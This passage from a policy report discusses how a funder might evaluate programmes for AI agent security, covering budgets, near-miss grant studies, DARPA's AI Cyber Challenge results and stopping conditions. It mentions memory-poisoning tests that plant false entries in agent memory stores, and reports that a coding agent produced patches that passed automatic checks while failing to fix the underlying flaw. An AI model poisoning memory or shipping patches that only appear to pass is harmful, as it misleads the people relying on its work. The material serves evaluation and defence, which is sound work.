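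Software upkeep needs its own line in the budget. At £160,000 a year for a researcher, one day a week for two years costs £64,000. That is about 6% of a £1m grant but nearly a third of a £200,000 one, so a small project should hand its software to a hub instead of maintaining it. The hub should run the software on a clean machine before the funder makes the final payment, while the people who wrote it are still available to answer questions.

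## Measuring whether the programme worked

Suppose the team working on origin labels finishes on time, hands its software to the hub and publishes two papers. The software and papers are outputs, which the programme produces directly. An outcome is a change in what other people do or suffer as a result. For example, firm C might start keeping the label when the assistant summarises an email, or manufacturers might lose less money to false bank details. A programme can meet all its output targets and have no outcomes, because suppliers are free to ignore the software.

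| After | Outputs to count | Outcomes to look for |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Test software released, weaknesses reported, researchers hired | Suppliers confirm the weaknesses and repair the first of them |
| Three years | Software that still runs on current products, researchers trained | Suppliers run the tests before each release, and buyers ask for them in contracts |
| Five years | Tests renewed with new attacks | Smaller losses and faster recovery |

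Incidents are the hardest outcome to interpret. A rise in reported thefts may only mean that companies have become better at noticing them, or that they use agents more. If thefts rose from 10 to 20 a year while payments by agents grew from one million to ten million, the rate would have fallen from 10 per million to two. The funder therefore needs to count payments as well as thefts, and should start collecting both figures before it makes the first award.

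### Comparing winners with near misses

In the additionality test, an official predicts what would happen without a grant. Once the programme is running, the official can check that prediction against what happened to rejected applicants. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would overstate the programme's effect, because the winners had better proposals to begin with.

Like the Czech subsidy study, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) dealt with this problem by comparing firms just above and just below the award line. The data covered more than 4,500 small firms that applied for energy research grants between 1995 and 2013. A Phase 1 grant paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was sound. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1m over two years.

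Each Phase 1 competition had an average of 11 applicants and 1.7 winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would receive money, and a separate office then set the number of awards. This kept anyone from placing a favoured applicant just above the cutoff, so the lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser were probably much alike. Howell checked that firms on either side of the cutoff had been similar before the award, which makes the grant the likely cause of later differences.

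| Outcome for the firm | Effect of a Phase 1 grant |
|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About 250% more, against an average of 12 |
| Employees | About 19% more |
| Total payroll | About 29% more |
| Revenue | About 15% more |
| Average wage | About 11% higher |
| Chance of later venture capital | 19% instead of 10% |

The venture capital figures come from *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the research. A grant might attract investors just because it marks a firm as promising, but Howell thought this unlikely to explain the effect (*Financing Innovation*, 2017). Santoleri et al. tested the idea directly in a European scheme and found that firms given a seal of quality without money did no better afterwards.

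The larger Phase 2 grants did much less. They doubled citation-weighted patents but had no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Phase 2 had too few applicants for a near-miss comparison, so Howell compared winners with losers in general, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The weak result may partly reflect who applied. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2, and that firms with venture capital were especially unlikely to apply. The rules barred firms that had changed their strategy or were mostly owned by investors.

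Howell had no data on whether anybody used the new technology, which is the outcome that matters most for agent security. A later study of US Air Force grants measured this and found that the military was more likely to adopt technology from firms that won competitions with open topics, while awards on tightly specified topics had no measurable effect. Because the Air Force ran both kinds of competition, it could learn how to change its programme as well as whether it worked. A funder of agent security could do the same by running a narrow call on permissions alongside one with an open topic.

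Such studies depend on records that a funder must keep from the start. The energy department's rankings and the names of losing firms were confidential, and Howell could use them only as an unpaid member of its staff. A new programme should save every score and rank, and ask all applicants to agree to a short survey three years later.

### Why a small programme learns little this way

Suppose a programme makes 60 awards and follows 60 near misses. Three years later, suppliers have adopted the results of 18 funded projects (30%) and of 12 projects that went ahead without the programme's money (20%). The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

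√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 60 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 points

The 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 7.9, or roughly −5 to +25 points, so the programme might have more than doubled adoption or slightly reduced it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference, the funder would need about 290 projects in each group. With 60 in each group, it would have the same chance only if the programme raised adoption from 20% to about 43%.

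However many projects there are, the comparison can also miss the benefits of shared research to firms that did not receive grants. Cohen et al. (2026) write that energy grants can stimulate complementary innovation by other firms in related fields. In the example of the ten firms and the £4m test suite, the firm that won the grant would gain no more from using the suite than the other nine. A near-miss study of the firms' security would then find no effect, because the project had reached all of them. The method can show whether grants helped teams do more research, but not whether that research made everybody's agents safer.

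### Comparing suppliers instead

A funder can learn more by controlling when suppliers receive help. Suppose 40 companies sell memory stores, and the hub offers each the standard recovery test and an engineer to help use it. The hub randomly chooses 20 companies to get this help in the first six months, and the other 20 get it afterwards. Just before the second group starts, an independent team plants false entries in all 40 products and measures how many good entries survive the repair.

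If the scores vary between companies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is

1.96 × 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 12 points

A gain of 15 points would therefore be distinguishable from chance with only 40 companies. However, half of them would have to wait six months, which is acceptable for a testing service but not for a warning about an attack already in use. The first group could also share the test with the second, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

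Some markets have only three or four suppliers, too few for any statistical comparison. The evaluator then has to trace each change to its cause. If firm C now keeps origin labels, the evaluator can ask when the feature entered its development plan and whether the engineers had read the funded research by then. If a competitor made the same change without seeing the research, that is evidence that firm C would have made it without the research too.

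### The record of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge has an unusually detailed public record for a publicly funded competition. It funded cyber defence systems that use AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software, so it offers little evidence about how to protect agents from hijacking. But it shows how much a programme's apparent results depend on what the funder counts.

The competition ran from 2023 to 2025 with $30.5m in prizes, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems searched copies of real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43.

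DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86% even though the teams had found no more flaws. The announcement also describes the 43 patches as 68% of the flaws the teams identified, but they are 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the teams found. Publishing the counts as well as the percentages lets outsiders catch such mistakes.

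The discovery rate in the semifinal had been 37%. Part of the rise may be due to different conditions, since the semifinal used five software projects and the final 28, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The AI models available to the teams had also improved in the year between the two rounds.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) supplied a baseline in *SoK* that the organisers had not. They tested the same planted flaws with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed, which is a better estimate of what the new systems added than their total of 54. However, the fuzzing ran in ideal laboratory conditions, while the finalists' systems had to handle many tasks at once for about 143 hours.

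Scores in the final also reflected reliability, not only skill at finding flaws. The winner scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. They could not establish exactly why some stopped, because the organisers collected data for live monitoring and scoring, not for later study. Several of the researchers belonged to the winning team and others worked for the organiser, so they had good access but were not outside evaluators.

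DARPA reports a cost of about $152 per competition task, and the slides give total spending of $359,000 on computing and AI models. Neither figure includes the two years of development or the prize pot, which was about 85 times as large as the $359,000. The $152 therefore estimates the cost of running a finished system, not what the public paid for the results.

Even the number of real flaws found by accident during the final is unsettled. DARPA announced 18, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, and Woeste reports that an outside firm reproduced 27. Some of the 27 had already been fixed by then, and others did not count as security problems under the affected project's rules.

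### What happened after the competition

DARPA then set aside $1.4m to reward the finalists for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste reports that one team later discovered 62 flaws, of which the software's maintainers had confirmed 43 and repaired 36. The funder should track each flaw through to repair, because the number discovered measures output, not whether software became safer.

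Operators of critical infrastructure, the users DARPA most wanted to reach, have been slower to adopt the systems. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five such operators. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment and others could not get permission to use them, problems that better technology would not solve.

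The competition had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of these flaws would have stayed hidden without it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos can also discover serious flaws, which suggests that companies would have developed some of this ability anyway. The finalists reply that their open-source tools are much cheaper to run, but several finalists sell related services.

### Published results from current programmes

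The British programmes offer much less evidence of whether they worked. The UK AI Security Institute requires Challenge Fund recipients to report progress against financial and other performance measures, but its grants page gives no results from those reports. The page also gives no results or evaluation for the 20 Systemic Safety projects, which it describes as still under way. ARIA's project page lists all seven Scaling Trust tooling projects as active and reports no results, which is unsurprising for a first group of grants.

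Long before a full evaluation is possible, both funders could publish a record of what each project team promised, what it delivered, which suppliers have used the work and whether the software still runs. An official designing a new programme could then see which kinds of project had produced work that suppliers used.

### Signs of success that mislead

A falling attack success rate is good news only if the attacks have kept up with the products. Suppose the funder saves a copy of the purchasing assistant from 2027, and in 2030 tests both versions with old and new attacks. The figures are invented:

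| | 2027 product | 2030 product |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written in 2027 | 30% | 3% |
| Attacks written in 2030 | 50% | 40% |

Against the 2027 attacks, the 2030 product looks ten times safer than the 2027 product. Against the 2030 attacks, the success rate is only a fifth lower for the new product than for the old one. Those attacks still succeed 40% of the time against the 2030 product, while the 2027 attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the 2027 product. Keeping the old product matters because without it, nobody could separate the effect of better defences from that of better attacks.

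Automatic checks can also pass bad work. Zhang and colleagues had a general-purpose coding agent write patches for the competition's planted flaws. Experts found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. A funder that pays for "verified repairs" should have people inspect a random sample of them.

Citations measure other researchers' interest. Howell's Phase 2 results show that citations can rise without any detectable commercial gain. In agent security, a paper describing a striking attack may collect hundreds of citations from papers on further attacks without any supplier changing its product.

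Released software is also weak evidence that a programme worked. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half a year later these were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems relied on the competition's cloud environment, which had shut down after the final. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in that environment.

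"Largely unusable" is a little strong, because four of the seven teams had added a version or a guide for local use. Chin and colleagues also come from the winning team's institutions and were presenting their own solution. Still, the effort to rescue the work was worthwhile. They moved the winning system to software that runs on ordinary machines and used it to find 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them serious. Funders could have the same work done at the start by requiring every tool to run outside the programme's own environment.

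### Indicators and conditions for stopping

The funder could judge the £20m programme on memory poisoning by five indicators. The thresholds here are illustrative, and the funder should publish its own before making the first award, because nobody will have results to defend yet.

| Indicator | When to check | Minimum | If the programme falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported weaknesses that suppliers have confirmed and repaired | 18 months | Half | Pay for repairs instead of more attacks |
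| Tools that an outside team can install and run on current products | A year after each release | Two-thirds | Fund no new tools until the hub has repaired or retired the old ones |
| Suppliers that run the tests before each release | Year 3 | 10 of 40 | Offer the tests to large buyers, and end the work if they do not want them either |
| Success rate of new attacks, on current products and saved old ones | Every year from year 2 | A fall of a fifth by year 3 | Move money to a different kind of defence |
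| Losses per million payments, and days to recovery | Year 5 | Better than in similar products that did not use the research | Do not renew the programme in its present form |

The thresholds apply to the programme as a whole, not to individual projects. A project that tests a promising defence and finds that it fails is still a success, and if a funder punished such results, researchers would soon propose only projects they expected to succeed. The thresholds also apply only from their set dates. Cancelling the programme in the second year because losses had not fallen would be premature, since suppliers might not yet have released products that use the research.

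The funder should end a line of work under some conditions, even if it is going well. If a group of vendors starts to publish an equally good test and keeps it open to everyone, public money for the programme's own test is buying something vendors already provide. If the research has produced a cheap remedy that suppliers still refuse to adopt, the problem is now for regulators or buyers to solve. And if funded teams publish attacks before suppliers can respond, and thieves repeatedly use them, the funder should suspend further releases until it has changed the disclosure terms.

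The people who run the programme should not decide alone whether it has met its conditions, because their jobs may depend on the answer. Setting aside 3% of the £20m would provide £600,000 for an independent evaluator, which would pay for nearly four years of a researcher's time at £160,000 a year. The evaluator should start when the programme does, because the saved products, the rankings of losing applicants and the early loss figures would be difficult or impossible to recover later.
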